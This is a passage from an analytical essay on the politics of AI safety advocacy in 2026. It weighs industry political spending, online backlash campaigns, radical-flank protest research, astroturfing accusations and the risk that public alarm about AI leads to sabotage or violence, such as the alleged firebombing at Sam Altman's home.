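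Luccioni and LaCroix also suspect that costly licensing rules would suit the largest companies, since smaller rivals could not afford to comply. *AI's bitter rivalry heads to Washington* (Pigman, 2026) reports a similar accusation from the other side of politics. Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering," meaning that it scares people to get rules that favour it. Such rules might reduce competition, but that would not necessarily make anyone build faster.

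The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, replies that AI companies discourage their own staff from discussing extinction, mostly through cultural pressure, and that the most worried employees keep resigning to speak out. A company that wanted more fear would presumably let them talk. This is a good answer to the idea that companies welcome every warning, but a weaker one to the idea that they want to control the message, since an essay by the chief executive may help a company in ways that an engineer's resignation does not.

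Luccioni and LaCroix make a conceptual argument and do not measure whether warnings raise investment. Brockman's behaviour suggests that public fear has drawbacks for the industry. Gizmodo's *OpenAI President Defends Trump Donations, Refuses to Comment on ICE* reports that he told Wired he was spending more on politics because public opinion was turning against AI. He would have had little reason to do that if he thought the fear was good for business.

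Public alarm could both speed AI up and slow it down if awe attracts investors while hostility turns voters and customers away. Campaigns that stress how powerful AI will become would then be more likely to advertise it. A campaign about electricity bills gives nobody a reason to buy shares in an AI company, but it doesn't address the danger that safety advocates care about most.

### The industry's political committees

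The founders of Leading the Future, the pro-industry spending network, presented it as a reaction to their opponents. At the launch in August 2025, its leaders said, "There is a vast force out there that's looking to slow down AI deployment" (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) listed countering "doomer" voices among the network's goals.

But the network is older than most of the public hostility it now faces. Obsolete's *OpenAI Says It’s Not Responsible for the Leading the Future Super PAC* dates the first conversations to 2025, when Brockman discussed the need for industry-friendly policies with OpenAI's head of global affairs and a lobbyist for the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz. Majorities of Americans turned against data centers only in February and March 2026, according to Fortune (2026).

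The prospect of regulation is a more likely cause. OpenAI and Andreessen Horowitz had both supported the ban on state AI laws that the Senate rejected in July 2025. Leading the Future later spent the most against Alex Bores, whose RAISE Act had passed New York's legislature with little public attention. Quiet lobbying for a safety law can evidently provoke the industry too, so the risk of provoking it is a weaker reason to prefer lobbying to public mobilization.

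Other industries have spent heavily on politics without being provoked by public fear of extinction. Leading the Future copied Fairshake, a committee that helped to defeat critics of cryptocurrency in 2024, and the two share a strategist. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) describes the same pattern in decades of spending by oil and drug companies. AI companies would probably have formed a network like this anyway, but Brockman's comments to Wired suggest that hostility increased the amount spent.

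Public hostility to AI also limited what the super PAC Leading the Future could do with its money. By February 2026, it planned advertisements about the economy and immigration that might not mention AI, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026).

A second group, Innovation Council Action, announced in March 2026 that it would spend more than $100 million. Fox News' *New pro-AI group backed by Trump allies plans $100M midterm spending push* reports that it had been raising money since late 2025 and had ranked members of Congress by their support for Trump's AI agenda. Its staff were certainly thinking about public alarm. Popular Information's *AI industry taps January 6 operative to run $100 million campaign* found that the group had written, and then taken down, web pages calling worries about jobs, energy use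 and safety "hoaxes."

The group's origin owes at least as much to party politics. Transformer's *What's happened to MAGA's $100m AI push?* reported that the White House disliked Leading the Future's support for Democrats as well as Republicans, and that people saw the new group as a solution. Almost three months after the launch, Transformer could find no record of spending, although the group can delay disclosing much of its activity. Hashim (2026), in *Innovation Council's directors include execs at David Sacks' VC firm*, later found that two of its three directors were senior executives at Sacks's investment firm.

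Neither group has clearly made AI development faster. By October, Leading the Future had gone a quarter without a new donation, and the investor Ron Conway, a founding donor, regretted giving to it. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*, add that Brockman withheld further money because OpenAI's staff were angry. The network even spent $200,000 supporting a congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act, a bill that followed the Hugging Face hacking. Hashim and Irwin think its founders underestimated how much money safety supporters, including employees of OpenAI and Anthropic, would raise against it. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported shortly before the election that the industry's committees were changing tactics because of hostility from both parties.

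Even if the network won the preemption law it wants, training might not speed up much, because neither California's frontier law nor New York's limits training. The larger danger is that the network's money prevents future limits. Frontier development would then continue as it does now, so AI would not slow down, but it would not speed up either.

### The campaign after Jacob Coxon's resignation

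Coxon posted his warning on 8 September 2026. The pollster David Shor, whom thezvi quotes, found that AI's salience rose as much in the following week as it had in the previous year, although it still ranked only 22nd of 39 issues. Days later Dario Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman and Elon Musk agreed.

Trump's government and its allies responded by attacking the people giving the warnings. One target was effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good and that funded much early work on AI safety. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported that senior voices in the administration had turned against the movement within a week of Coxon's post. *Behind the Trump administration’s pro-AI meme campaign* (Gold, 2026) says the administration cast effective altruists as the enemy. *Trump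 allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (Curi and Caputo, 2026) describes an effort to make Amodei the face of "doomerism."

In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, an article in the newsletter Model Republic, Johnston (2026) tried to find out who was driving the attacks online. Using keyword searches and AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 posts on X and identified dozens of accounts spreading them. He sorted the posts into nine lines of attack. Some called effective altruism a "doomer cult" or tied AI safety to the "woke left," while others argued that existing liability law made new rules unnecessary. People had made all of these arguments before, but each became much more common right after Coxon resigned.

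Johnston concluded that much of the activity came from an overlapping network of accounts linked to the White House, Andreessen Horowitz, Leading the Future, Innovation Council Action and similar groups. People with no known ties to the industry also posted heavily, including a few on the left who think safety fears are industry hype.

The counts are good evidence about timing but much weaker evidence of coordination, because people who dislike the same idea will post about it at the same time even if nobody organizes them. Johnston also picked the accounts because they were spreading the attacks, so his collection can't show what share of all such criticism came from the industry. A count of posts also can't show whether anyone changed their mind. Some of the posts were probably responses to Amodei rather than Coxon. For example, critics attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems,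 and Johnston thinks Amodei's proposal for outside evaluators drew their attention to it.

Johnston has a side in this dispute. He works at the Midas Project, an AI industry watchdog, and had already published several investigations of Leading the Future's affiliates. His opponents make the same accusation against people who promoted a slowdown. The Stanford Review's *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* traces those people's past jobs, donors and personal connections, and concludes that they planned the alarm. Shared donors show that people are connected, but neither side can prove a plan from that alone. Johnston grants that well-funded groups are spreading warnings about AI and that they deserve scrutiny.

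The industry's allies had the means for such a campaign before September. In January 2026, *Right-wing pundits suddenly hate an AI bill* (Johnston, 2026) pointed out suspiciously similar posts by more than a dozen conservative influencers against a bill to keep advanced AI chips out of China. That spring, according to Obsolete, marketing agencies working for a sister organization of Leading the Future offered influencers deals such as $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. Warnings about Chinese AI matter more for acceleration than insults about doomers, because fear of China is an argument for building faster.

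Dossier's *The AI Doomers Have Awakened a Sleeping Giant* claims that the alarm did backfire in this way. The newsletter, which is hostile to safety advocates, says they provoked a powerful coalition and that Trump responded by pushing the US to move faster. Trump did reject a slowdown, but he was already committed to the race, and his government also gave safety advocates some of what they wanted. Hashim and Irwin write that in October the government's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risks, including loss of control over models, and began work on a system for reporting incidents.

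### Whether enmity makes cooperation harder

Alarm could also speed AI up by making it harder to agree to slow down. Enemies try less hard than other opponents to find terms that suit both sides, and publicly calling two leaders enemies can help make them enemies, even if the claim is true. A developer that expects a rival or a government to crush it has little reason to share safety information or accept a joint limit, and good reason to get ahead.

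The main reply is that hostility can be one-sided. If AI companies already treat the public as an obstacle to be beaten, a public that keeps looking for common ground may lose. Fighting back could give the companies a new reason to negotiate. The risk is that they fight harder instead and win, since they have more money. It also becomes harder to persuade their staff that the work is dangerous once they see the critics as people who wish them harm.

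Campaigners can speak out and still reduce the risk that public alarm speeds AI up. They can accuse a company of negligence instead of malice, and condemn what a researcher does without calling him a murderer. Someone who hears that he is evil may stop listening, or decide he has nothing left to lose by carrying on. Even bitter enemies can keep some rules, as countries at war have done with chemical weapons. But advocates who avoid any statement that might promote enmity will sometimes have to leave out things they believe are true.

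Events in September 2026 fit neither view perfectly. The alarm brought rival developers closer, at least in their statements, when Altman and Musk endorsed Amodei's proposal. But relations between safety advocates and the White House got worse, and Trump ended efforts toward a global agreement. Sacks had accused Anthropic of fear-mongering by February, seven months before Coxon resigned, which supports the reply that one side was already treating the other as an enemy. The alarm seems to have widened an existing feud from one company to a whole movement. It may also have made a treaty harder for Trump to accept, though he was already hostile to most limits on AI.

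### Rushing ahead of the rules

A company that expects a ban might hurry to finish whatever the ban would cover. It could start a large training run early, or release a model before a testing requirement takes effect. Data center developers have an especially clear incentive to hurry, since early approval often shields a project from later restrictions.

The case for this effect rests mostly on such incentives, and the evidence for it is indirect. Governments may have rushed to test nuclear weapons before the 1963 treaty, but they may also have been making up for time lost during an earlier voluntary halt. The leaders of the biggest AI companies responded to the alarm of September 2026 by publicly calling for a slower pace, though they could still hurry in private. Settling the question would require comparing companies' training and release schedules before and after a strict law became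 likely, and companies mostly keep those schedules secret.

AI companies are already racing one another. A company that is training models as fast as it can get chips can't go much faster, however alarmed the public becomes. It could still save time by cutting back on safety testing, which would increase the danger without making its models more capable.

A rush before a ban might also matter less than the halt that follows. If companies bring a year's work forward by three months and then have to stop, frontier AI ends up less advanced than it would have been without the ban. If the ban never passes, the work still finishes three months early, with no halt to offset it. Legislators can weaken the incentive to rush by writing rules that apply to every system above a certain capability, including those that companies have already trained, because exempting existing systems rewards companies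 for finishing before the ban.

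## What radical campaigns do to moderate advocates

Most AI safety organizations write reports, advise officials and negotiate over bills rather than protest, and they need officials to take them seriously. More radical campaigners in the same cause may change how much support these moderates get, which sociologists call the radical flank effect. An organization that asks for audits may look reasonable next to activists who block roads. But people may also decide that the whole cause attracts fanatics and stop listening to anyone in it.

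The sociologist Herbert Haines coined the term "radical flank effect." NationofChange's *Radical tactics are likely to help the climate movement, not hurt it* (2022) describes his study of donations to seven major American civil rights organizations between 1952 and 1970, which he took as evidence that radicals had helped moderates. Such records can't easily establish cause and effect. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg point out in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022) that a group may turn to extreme tactics because a moderate rival is already winning.

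### What the experiments found

Simpson and colleagues ran two online experiments. In the first, 1,116 people read about two animal rights groups. Some read that the first group held marches and teach-ins, while others read that it blocked traffic, doused meat trucks with blood and sometimes advocated violence against farmers. Everyone then read the same description of a second, peaceful group. Support for the peaceful group averaged 5.25 on a seven-point scale among people who had read about the extreme tactics, and 5.01 among the rest. In the second experiment, with 1,656 people and two climate groups, the corresponding averages were 73 and 69 on a 100-point scale. Republicans reacted much as Democrats did. The radical groups themselves lost support, but participants did not turn against the wider cause.

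The researchers also varied the first group's demands separately from its tactics. When the climate group wanted to end all fossil fuel use within a year, participants thought it more extreme but supported the moderate group no more or less. This matters for AI safety because its best-known radicals are radical mainly in their demands. PauseAI and MIRI's leaders want an international halt, which they pursue through lawful protests and a book. In a discussion of a forum post by Buck, a PauseAI volunteer argued that "a radical flank primes an audience for moderate persuasion." If the experiments are a guide, though, demanding a halt will do little to make audits look moderate or to discredit the people who ask for them.

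In November 2022 the climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues, 2024) reports on a survey of 1,415 people before and after the protests. Support for Friends of the Earth, a moderate environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%, and people who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to identify more with Friends of the Earth. Because the whole country could see the protests, the study had no comparison group, and other news may have contributed. The study also found signs of polarization. Among people who had felt little connection to moderate climate groups, greater awareness of Just Stop Oil tended to go with less support for climate policies.

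Cathy Rogers, a researcher at Social Change Lab, told Transformer that a radical flank can raise a topic's profile so that "all boats rise," or can tarnish a whole movement, especially if people turn violent. She gave Insulate Britain as an example of the first effect. Its roadblocks were unpopular but drew a lot of attention to home insulation. The group said it had failed, but according to Social Change Lab, moderate groups then made progress that led to changes in policy.

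Later experiments have been less encouraging for radicals. In *The Radical Flank* (2024), Dasch, Bellm and colleagues gave 485 British people a fictitious news story about two groups protesting against a university's cuts to green catering. The peaceful group clearly gained support when the other group harassed people who showed no interest in its petition and held a demonstration that injured a security guard. In a similar study of 455 Americans about an anti-fracking campaign, the peaceful group gained support only among people who already sympathized with the cause. In *Replication of The Radical Flank* (2025), Kane repeated the British study with 127 Americans and found almost no effect.

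The preprint *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports the largest experiment, in which 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, an office occupation, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme protests reduced support for the group responsible, willingness to join the climate movement and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme protests caused larger drops, and a more moderate group did not benefit.

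To make these results comparable, the table gives the change in support for the moderate group in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary. Researchers usually call 0.2 a small effect and 0.5 a medium one.

| Experiment | Participants | Change in support for moderates |
|---|---|---|
| Simpson and colleagues, animal rights | 1,116 | +0.14 |
| Simpson and colleagues, climate | 1,656 | +0.14 |
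| Dasch and colleagues, Britain | 485 | +0.50 |
| Dasch and colleagues, United States | 455 | +0.16 (not significant) |
| Kane | 127 | +0.03 (not significant) |
| *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* | 8,001 | No gain found |

The benefit to moderates is probably small where it exists. Kane's sample was big enough to cast doubt on a gain of 0.50, but far too small to rule out one of 0.14. All of these experiments measured reactions minutes after people had read about the protests. Simpson and colleagues warn that reading about two groups in quick succession makes the contrast between them sharper than in ordinary life.

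The French result is more worrying for safety advocates because the damage extended to policy, which matters more to them than any organization's popularity. However, Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports on two experiments, with 178 Australian students and 511 British adults, in which extreme protests hurt the activists' image but not support for the climate movement. Dasch and colleagues cite some evidence of harm outside experiments, from research that found a Green party received fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage.

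### Whether people can tell the groups apart

Leicht accepts that activists can help moderates, as long as people see the two as clearly distinct. He doubts that AI safety can meet this condition, for three reasons. The same donors are likely to fund both the movement and the policy organizations. The field's institutions also share people, and he notes that MATS, a training program for safety researchers, had begun preparing young people to build a movement. Finally, few outsiders know the field, so a protest may be the first thing they hear about "AI safety," and they will apply that impression to everyone who uses the name. He points to the damage the field suffered after the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, the cryptocurrency billionaire who had donated to it and was later convicted of fraud.

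An Austrian experiment reported in the preprint *They're going too far* comes closest to testing this argument. Researchers asked 1,407 adults about a moderate climate group that either endorsed the actions of another group, which was radical or peaceful, or distanced itself from them. When the moderates distanced themselves, support for them was about half a standard deviation higher if the other group was radical than if it was peaceful. The moderates neither gained nor lost support when they endorsed the radicals.

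This supports only part of Leicht's argument. Moderates who can't separate themselves from radicals seem to lose the benefit of the contrast, but Leicht also expects the association to harm them, and in Austria even an open endorsement did not hurt them. However, the participants judged two invented groups with different names and were told nothing about shared donors or staff. Simpson and colleagues think the benefit could shrink or even reverse if opponents convinced the public that a movement's radicals and moderates were really one group.

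Opponents of AI safety were already trying to do this when they traced the connections between people who called for a slowdown in September 2026. Some of the links they look for are real. The Center for AI Safety incubated Humans First and lent it money, so it would struggle to claim that it has no connection to the group's campaign against data centers.

All of these studies also surveyed members of the public, whereas moderates depend heavily on officials. According to Leicht, senior officials in Trump's administration were already tracking AI safety funding in 2025 and dismissing much of the advice they could link to the major donors. Officials who track funding that closely are unlikely to be impressed by a press release condemning a protest. Leicht's case is strongest here, because the experiments don't show how such officials react.

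Moderates can still distance themselves from anyone they have not funded or trained. Transformer reported that Stop AI and PauseAI both condemned violence when OpenAI locked down its San Francisco offices over an alleged threat by a Stop AI member. The Austrian experiment suggests that such statements help. Leicht advises safety donors to dissociate themselves clearly from movement-building, which would help in the same way. If someone else built the movement anyway, it might even benefit moderates.

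Radical groups could lose support when people compare them with moderate ones. In the American study by Dasch and colleagues, support for a violent group fell from 2.70 to 1.91 on a seven-point scale when readers could compare it with a peaceful one. Protesters who break no laws would presumably lose less. But a strategist who thinks only a pause would prevent catastrophe has little reason to help groups that ask for audits if doing so weakens the groups demanding a pause.

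### Whether organizing makes public support look manufactured

Leicht makes a separate argument about astroturfing, which applies however protesters behave. He says politicians care about an anti-AI movement of 5,000 people mainly because it may indicate that many more voters feel the same way, not because they want those 5,000 votes. If a donor recruited and trained the 5,000, their activism is much weaker evidence of what other voters think, and politicians may start to doubt people who got involved without any help.

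Advocates of mobilization reply that a vote counts no matter who prompted it. Leicht calls this view reductive, because politicians usually have to act before an election and must guess how people will vote. But they can base that guess on independent polls as well as on activists, such as the poll in which 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast. Polls are poor at measuring how many of those people care enough to vote on the issue. For that, politicians look to phone calls, rallies and letters, which are also the easiest things for a donor to pay for.

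John Sherman of the AI Risk Network argued to Leicht for organizing, saying that people trust their neighbours more than experts and that politicians will do nothing without mass pressure. Leicht answered that he did not object to people getting involved on their own, but that accusations of astroturfing would hurt work like Sherman's too. He added that nobody needs to build a movement if the public is as concerned as Sherman believes, and that it is probably better not to build one that requires coordination.

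That reply leaves out the most common situation, in which people are concerned but do nothing until someone organizes them. In the three-country experiment on political messages about AI, almost 43% of participants said they would sign a petition and about 3% did. A group that helps the other 40% act would not be inventing their opinion. Donors and trained organizers have supported many movements that nobody now considers fake, including the civil rights groups whose donations Haines studied. The accusation is fairer when organizers hide who pays them or claim to speak for people who have not joined.

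Accusations of astroturfing do not seem to have hurt the movement against data centers much. In the 2026 elections, local voters went against the industry on 40 of 41 data center measures, and nobody can plausibly dismiss a majority in a secret ballot as paid activists. Some Republican candidates in close races also turned against data centers, even though parts of the conservative media called that opposition a front for the left.

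Radical campaigns may do more harm to moderate advocates of frontier AI safety than to moderate opponents of data centers. Seven in ten Americans already opposed data centers near their homes, so a candidate could hear the organizers' complaint from neighbours who had never met an organizer. No state or town has voted on limits to AI training, and politicians have to judge public demand for such limits largely from campaigns that safety donors often fund.

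The Senate's 2025 vote against preemption doesn't show whether radical campaigns help or hurt moderate advocates. Leicht says PauseAI played a tiny part compared with the push led by Steve Bannon, so the industry's allies had no safety group to blame. But those allies might have lost even if PauseAI had done more, because 17 Republican governors opposed the measure for their own reasons.

### Groups that speak for one constituency

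Leicht favors a variety of small organizations over a broad movement. Each should be able to credibly claim to represent particular people on an issue they care about. His model is Encode, which combined its standing as a youth group with legislation against child sexual abuse material. Others could represent workers worried about their jobs or artists worried about copyright. Such a group has a fixed purpose, so more popular causes are less likely to take it over. Outsiders would not think of it as an AI safety group, so a scandal involving either the group or safety researchers would do little damage to the other.

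These groups can work well together when they want to stop something. The opponents of preemption were largely such groups, including musicians protecting their voices and parents protecting their children. These groups are less suited to winning limits on frontier development, because a law against abusive images or unlicensed copying still lets companies train larger models, and no existing constituency is mainly concerned with limiting frontier development.

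Encode has worked on catastrophic risk by co-sponsoring California's Senate Bill 53, which suggests that a youth group can help pass a frontier safety law without a mass movement behind it. But as Encode does more of this work, more people will see it as a safety group, and it will lose the separation that Leicht values. The bill also contained no limit on training, so its passage doesn't show that a narrow group could win one.

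Narrow groups can also be accused of astroturfing. If safety donors fund an artists' group to win votes on frontier AI, its members may feel used when they find out, and its opponents will be able to attack it more effectively than they could an openly funded PauseAI chapter. Funding narrow groups works best when the members would have wanted the group anyway and know who funds it. Donors can look for such groups and support them, but they can't create them whenever they need allies for a bill.

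## Whether alarm about AI leads to sabotage or violence

Most opponents of AI express their anger through protests, petitions and votes. But in April 2026 someone shot at a local politician's home over a data center, and four days later a man who had written about human extinction allegedly firebombed the home of OpenAI's chief executive. Some critics of mobilizing the public argue that louder warnings will produce more attackers. Advocates reply that an organized, peaceful movement gives angry people an alternative to violence.

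### The incidents and what is known about motive

Shortly before one in the morning on 6 April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of Ron Gibson, a city councilman in Indianapolis, while he and his eight-year-old son slept. The attacker left a note opposing data centers. Five days earlier, a city commission had rezoned land in Gibson's district for a $500 million data center that he publicly supported and residents had protested. Police called the shooting targeted, and the FBI joined the investigation. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026), a Brazilian article on a study by the American think tank Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), reported no known arrest by late October. The note makes the grievance fairly clear, but nobody has publicly identified the attacker.

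On 10 April, according to prosecutors, Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, threw a firebomb at Sam Altman's house in San Francisco and set a gate alight. Less than an hour later he allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody was hurt. California prosecutors charged him with attempting to murder Altman and a security guard, and he could face 19 years to life in prison. He also faces federal firearm and explosives charges with maximum sentences of 10 and 20 years, according to AP's *Man accused of attacking OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home pleads not guilty* (2026). He has pleaded not guilty to the state and federal charges.

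The evidence of motive is strongest in this case. Court filings say Moreno-Gama described AI as a danger to humanity, and he had published posts about extinction. The Indian Express' *Suspect in attack at Sam Altman’s home* reports that an FBI official called the attack planned. But his lawyer says he was suffering from acute psychosis. At a July hearing, the court heard that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, an alternative to ordinary prosecution, though the defence was not then seeking it (ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026)). Both explanations could be true, since what a person fears during a mental health crisis can come from what he has read.

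Two days after the firebombing, police arrested two people, aged 23 and 25, on suspicion of negligent discharge (firing a gun carelessly) over a shot near Altman's house. Police released them while the investigation continued, and they reportedly had no connection to Moreno-Gama. *AI populism's warning shots* treated the incident as a second attack on Altman, but it doesn't belong on a list of anti-AI attacks unless investigators find that the pair aimed at the house because of AI.

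On 21 June, an explosion and fire damaged an electricity substation that serves data centers in Mesa, Arizona. A grand jury later indicted Xander McLendon, 23, on charges including arson and burglary, according to KJZZ's *AZ man faces 5 felony charges* (2026). His trial is set for 10 March 2027, according to FOX 10 Phoenix's *Man accused of causing explosion at Mesa SRP substation*. Neither report gives a motive. The link to data centers makes an anti-AI motive possible, but Americans have attacked substations for other reasons. Prosecutors announced the indictment only in November, so counts of such incidents may lag by months.

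Other cases are further from frontier AI. According to the CSIS study, vandals had destroyed more than 240 AI-equipped licence plate cameras in the United States by early September, which suggests anger at surveillance. *Protestors Ransack AI Lab* (Wilkins, 2026) reported that month that protesters had wrecked an AI laboratory and left graffiti urging people to burn data centers. AlterNet, relaying a Guardian investigation, mentions an Italian influencer accused of plotting attacks on technology, and two "ecofascists" who attacked a San Diego mosque and listed AI-generated junk among their complaints. The choice of a mosque suggests that AI was a minor part of the motive for that attack.

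Opposition to data centers has also led to many arrests. Morales (2026), in *At least 37 people arrested in 2026 so far for protesting*, reports that most of those arrested by early August had acted peacefully and broken only minor rules. However, local officials have received threats, according to Gliha and Freeman (2026), in *Community debates over data centers boiling over into arrests, reported threats*.

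Of these cases, therefore, only Moreno-Gama's has substantial evidence that fear of extinction played a part. The attack on Gibson was about a local building project. CSIS says both attacks fit its definition of terrorism, but it found no link between them and no organized campaign. It also found white supremacists in Michigan and Texas combining opposition to data centers with antisemitic messages, so people with older hatreds may adopt the issue too.

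### The path from fear to violence

A person may come to believe that AI will probably kill everyone within a few years, that no government will stop it, and that a few well-known executives are to blame. Most people who believe this will campaign, change career or try not to think about it. The fear is that a few will decide violence is justified. Transformer compares their reasoning to the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a person can save many lives by diverting a runaway trolley so that it kills one. Even if killing one person to save many were justified, the comparison would fail, because other people would continue an executive's work after his death and the killing would not avert the danger.

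The path from alarm about AI to sabotage or violence has four parts: extreme stakes, little time, no lawful remedy and named culprits. *Beyond Misuse*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, draws on research into political violence that is relevant to all four, but more relevant to some than to others.

The lack of a lawful remedy has the best support. The article identifies the belief that institutions are closed as the most consistent precondition for grievances to turn into action. CSIS gives the example of the African National Congress (ANC). After South African police suppressed the Sharpeville protest in 1960 and the government banned the ANC, some members concluded that peaceful politics had become impossible, and an armed wing began sabotage in 1961. Americans who fear AI can still vote, protest and sue, so the comparison holds only for those who think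 these methods cannot work in time.

Research also indicates that people are more likely to move from discontent to action when they can blame someone identifiable. AI often makes blame hard to assign, since no single person may have decided to dismiss a worker or refuse a benefit. *Beyond Misuse* argues that people may then turn their anger on whoever is most visible. If so, a campaign about jobs that blames a handful of billionaires could give people a culprit just as effectively as a campaign about extinction.

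It is less certain that believing in a deadline makes people more likely to become violent. According to the article, technology changes faster than laws and welfare systems can respond, which makes institutions look closed. This claim is about slow governments, so it isn't evidence about the effect of believing in a deadline.

There is also little evidence that extreme stakes alone lead to sabotage or violence. *Beyond Misuse* treats fear of extinction as unusual because the harm has not happened yet. Whether that fear leads to violence depends on whether a person believes the warning and has given up on lawful action. The article suggests Moreno-Gama as a possible example, but one unproven case can't establish a pattern, and the article says that it does not test its theory.

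Any such theory also has to explain why attacks are so rare. Hundreds of millions of people worry about AI, and fewer than a handful had allegedly acted violently on those worries when the article appeared. *Beyond Misuse* therefore claims only that grievances are necessary for this kind of violence, and relies on other research to explain who acts. The psychologists Clark McCauley and Sophia Moskalenko, for example, distinguish radical opinions from radical action, since most people who adopt a radical opinion never take radical action. CSIS adds that some attackers want recognition from a radical community, often online, and that one attack can inspire others.

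### Whether warnings produce attackers or movements restrain them

In *AI populism's warning shots*, Jasmine Sun makes a cautious version of the first prediction. She does not blame the April attacks on safety campaigners or critical journalists, but says people should expect such warnings, especially the more inflammatory ones, to lead to violence. Transformer argues the opposite, that the attack on Altman may have been foreseeable because safety advocates sounded the alarm before they had built a broad coalition that could turn people's anger into political action.

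Transformer's main evidence is the climate movement. For decades activists have told the public that human survival is at stake, yet attacks on oil executives have not risen in step with the movement. This is good evidence that talk of extinction does not reliably turn people violent. But climate change happens over decades, and everyone who drives a car shares some of the blame. A person who fears AI may think there are only a few years left and be able to name those responsible.

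The movement against nuclear weapons and nuclear power is a closer comparison. A nuclear war could have killed hundreds of millions of people with very little warning, and protesters knew which governments and companies to blame. CSIS notes that Cold War protests were nevertheless mostly peaceful, apart from some property damage. This could be because fear is only weakly linked to violence, or because protesters had effective ways to act on their fear, since the movement had large organizations and won a treaty.

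Radical environmentalists are harder to explain with the outlet argument. According to *Beyond Misuse*, the Earth Liberation Front carried out 239 significant arsons or bombings between 1995 and 2010, even though environmentalists could have joined many large, lawful groups. The organization began in Britain in 1992 among members of Earth First! who refused to give up sabotage when others wanted a more popular movement. A rule against violence may therefore drive out the most radical members without changing their minds. Still, even these committed activists generally limited their attacks to property.

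From the 1980s to the 2000s, some animal rights extremists used bombs and intimidation against individual researchers. They claimed that laws protecting cruelty were illegitimate and that a higher duty allowed them to break those laws. *Beyond Misuse* suggests that scholars who say AI threatens humanity and that governance has failed may be laying the basis for a similar justification of violence. That is unfair to scholars who oppose violence, because the extremists' justification also required the claim that individuals may take the law into their own hands. But people on the fringe of a movement can add that claim themselves, whatever its leaders say.

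Alarm can also lead to attacks when no movement organizes it. In the spring of 2020, false rumours spread on social media linking 5G phone masts to COVID-19, and people in several places soon began attacking the masts. This fits both predictions, since a frightening message came first and no established organization could offer believers a lawful campaign or tell them to stop.

The AI cases don't settle the question either. Moreno-Gama had contact with the kind of group that is supposed to provide an outlet. Over about two years he reportedly posted 34 messages on the public chat server of PauseAI, which forbids its members to break the law, and his lawyer says he had publicly advocated peaceful measures. Advocates could answer that posting in a chat server is very different from meeting the same people every week, and that he may never have had a real outlet. This is plausible, but it makes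 the argument hard to test, because anyone who turns violent can be said to have lacked a real outlet.

Residents of Gibson's district had public meetings and protests as outlets, but they had just lost. In the same month, voters in a small Missouri town removed half their city council over a $6 billion data center, Futurism reports. An outlet probably prevents more violence when people think they can win by using it. If so, the many local votes against data centers in November should make attacks over data centers less likely, but people who want limits on frontier training have had no comparable victory.

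The two predictions can also both be true. If one in five million alarmed people turned to violence, ten million alarmed people would include two attackers, and fifty million would include ten. Organizers who raised the number of alarmed people from ten million to fifty million would have to cut the rate of violence by 80% to keep the number of attackers at two. Nobody knows the real rate or how much organizing changes it.

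The case for organizing looks stronger if layoffs and data centers will make people alarmed and angry whatever campaigners do, because organizers would then add few potential attackers and might restrain some who already exist. The Soufan Center (2025), which studies extremism, warned five months before the April attacks that opposition to AI could turn violent. It pointed mainly to worries about jobs and quality of life, and to young people's anger at corporations. The Debrief quotes a similar official warning that the upheaval AI causes over the next five years might lead to unrest and extremist violence.

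### How safety groups and the public reacted

After the attack on Altman, PauseAI said that it "unequivocally condemns this attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment." Many of Altman's harshest critics in the safety field also condemned the attack.

MIRI's leaders have a harder message to explain because their proposal involves force. In a 2023 article for Time, Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote that governments should be willing to bomb a data center that breaks an international ban on training powerful AI. He has argued against violence by individuals, which he says would not stop AI. Most people accept a similar distinction between police and vigilantes. But a reader who agrees about the danger and doubts that governments will act may pay less attention to who is supposed to use force.

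The Center for AI Safety hired John Sherman, a campaigner who wants to make unsafe AI bad for business, as its director of public engagement. It parted with him a little over two weeks later because clips had surfaced in which he told podcast listeners that the proper reaction to the AI race was to go to the laboratories and burn them down. The center said such statements did not reflect its values. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want to shut AI down once they learned that companies were risking their lives.

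He was speaking hypothetically, and no evidence connects his remark to any attack. The center's quick response shows that a safety organization can enforce a standard for its own staff. But it could not control what Sherman did next, and according to Transformer, he still describes AI in intense and exaggerated terms.

Outside the safety field, many people online welcomed the attack on Altman. Transformer found admiring jokes on Reddit, and it found Instagram users asking, some under their full names, how to contribute to the suspect's bail. Some people had treated Luigi Mangione the same way after police arrested him for the killing of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, Brian Thompson, in December 2024. In an Emerson College poll taken about a week after the killing, 41% of voters aged 18 to 29 called it at least somewhat acceptable.

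The comments suggest that the suspect's apparent motive differed from that of his admirers. Moreno-Gama wrote about extinction, while many of the people cheering seemed angry at rich executives. The comments come from people who chose to post, so they do not show what most Americans think. But a future attacker who wants approval could find it among people who have never worried about superintelligence, so broad public hostility might encourage violence even if it does not supply the original motive.

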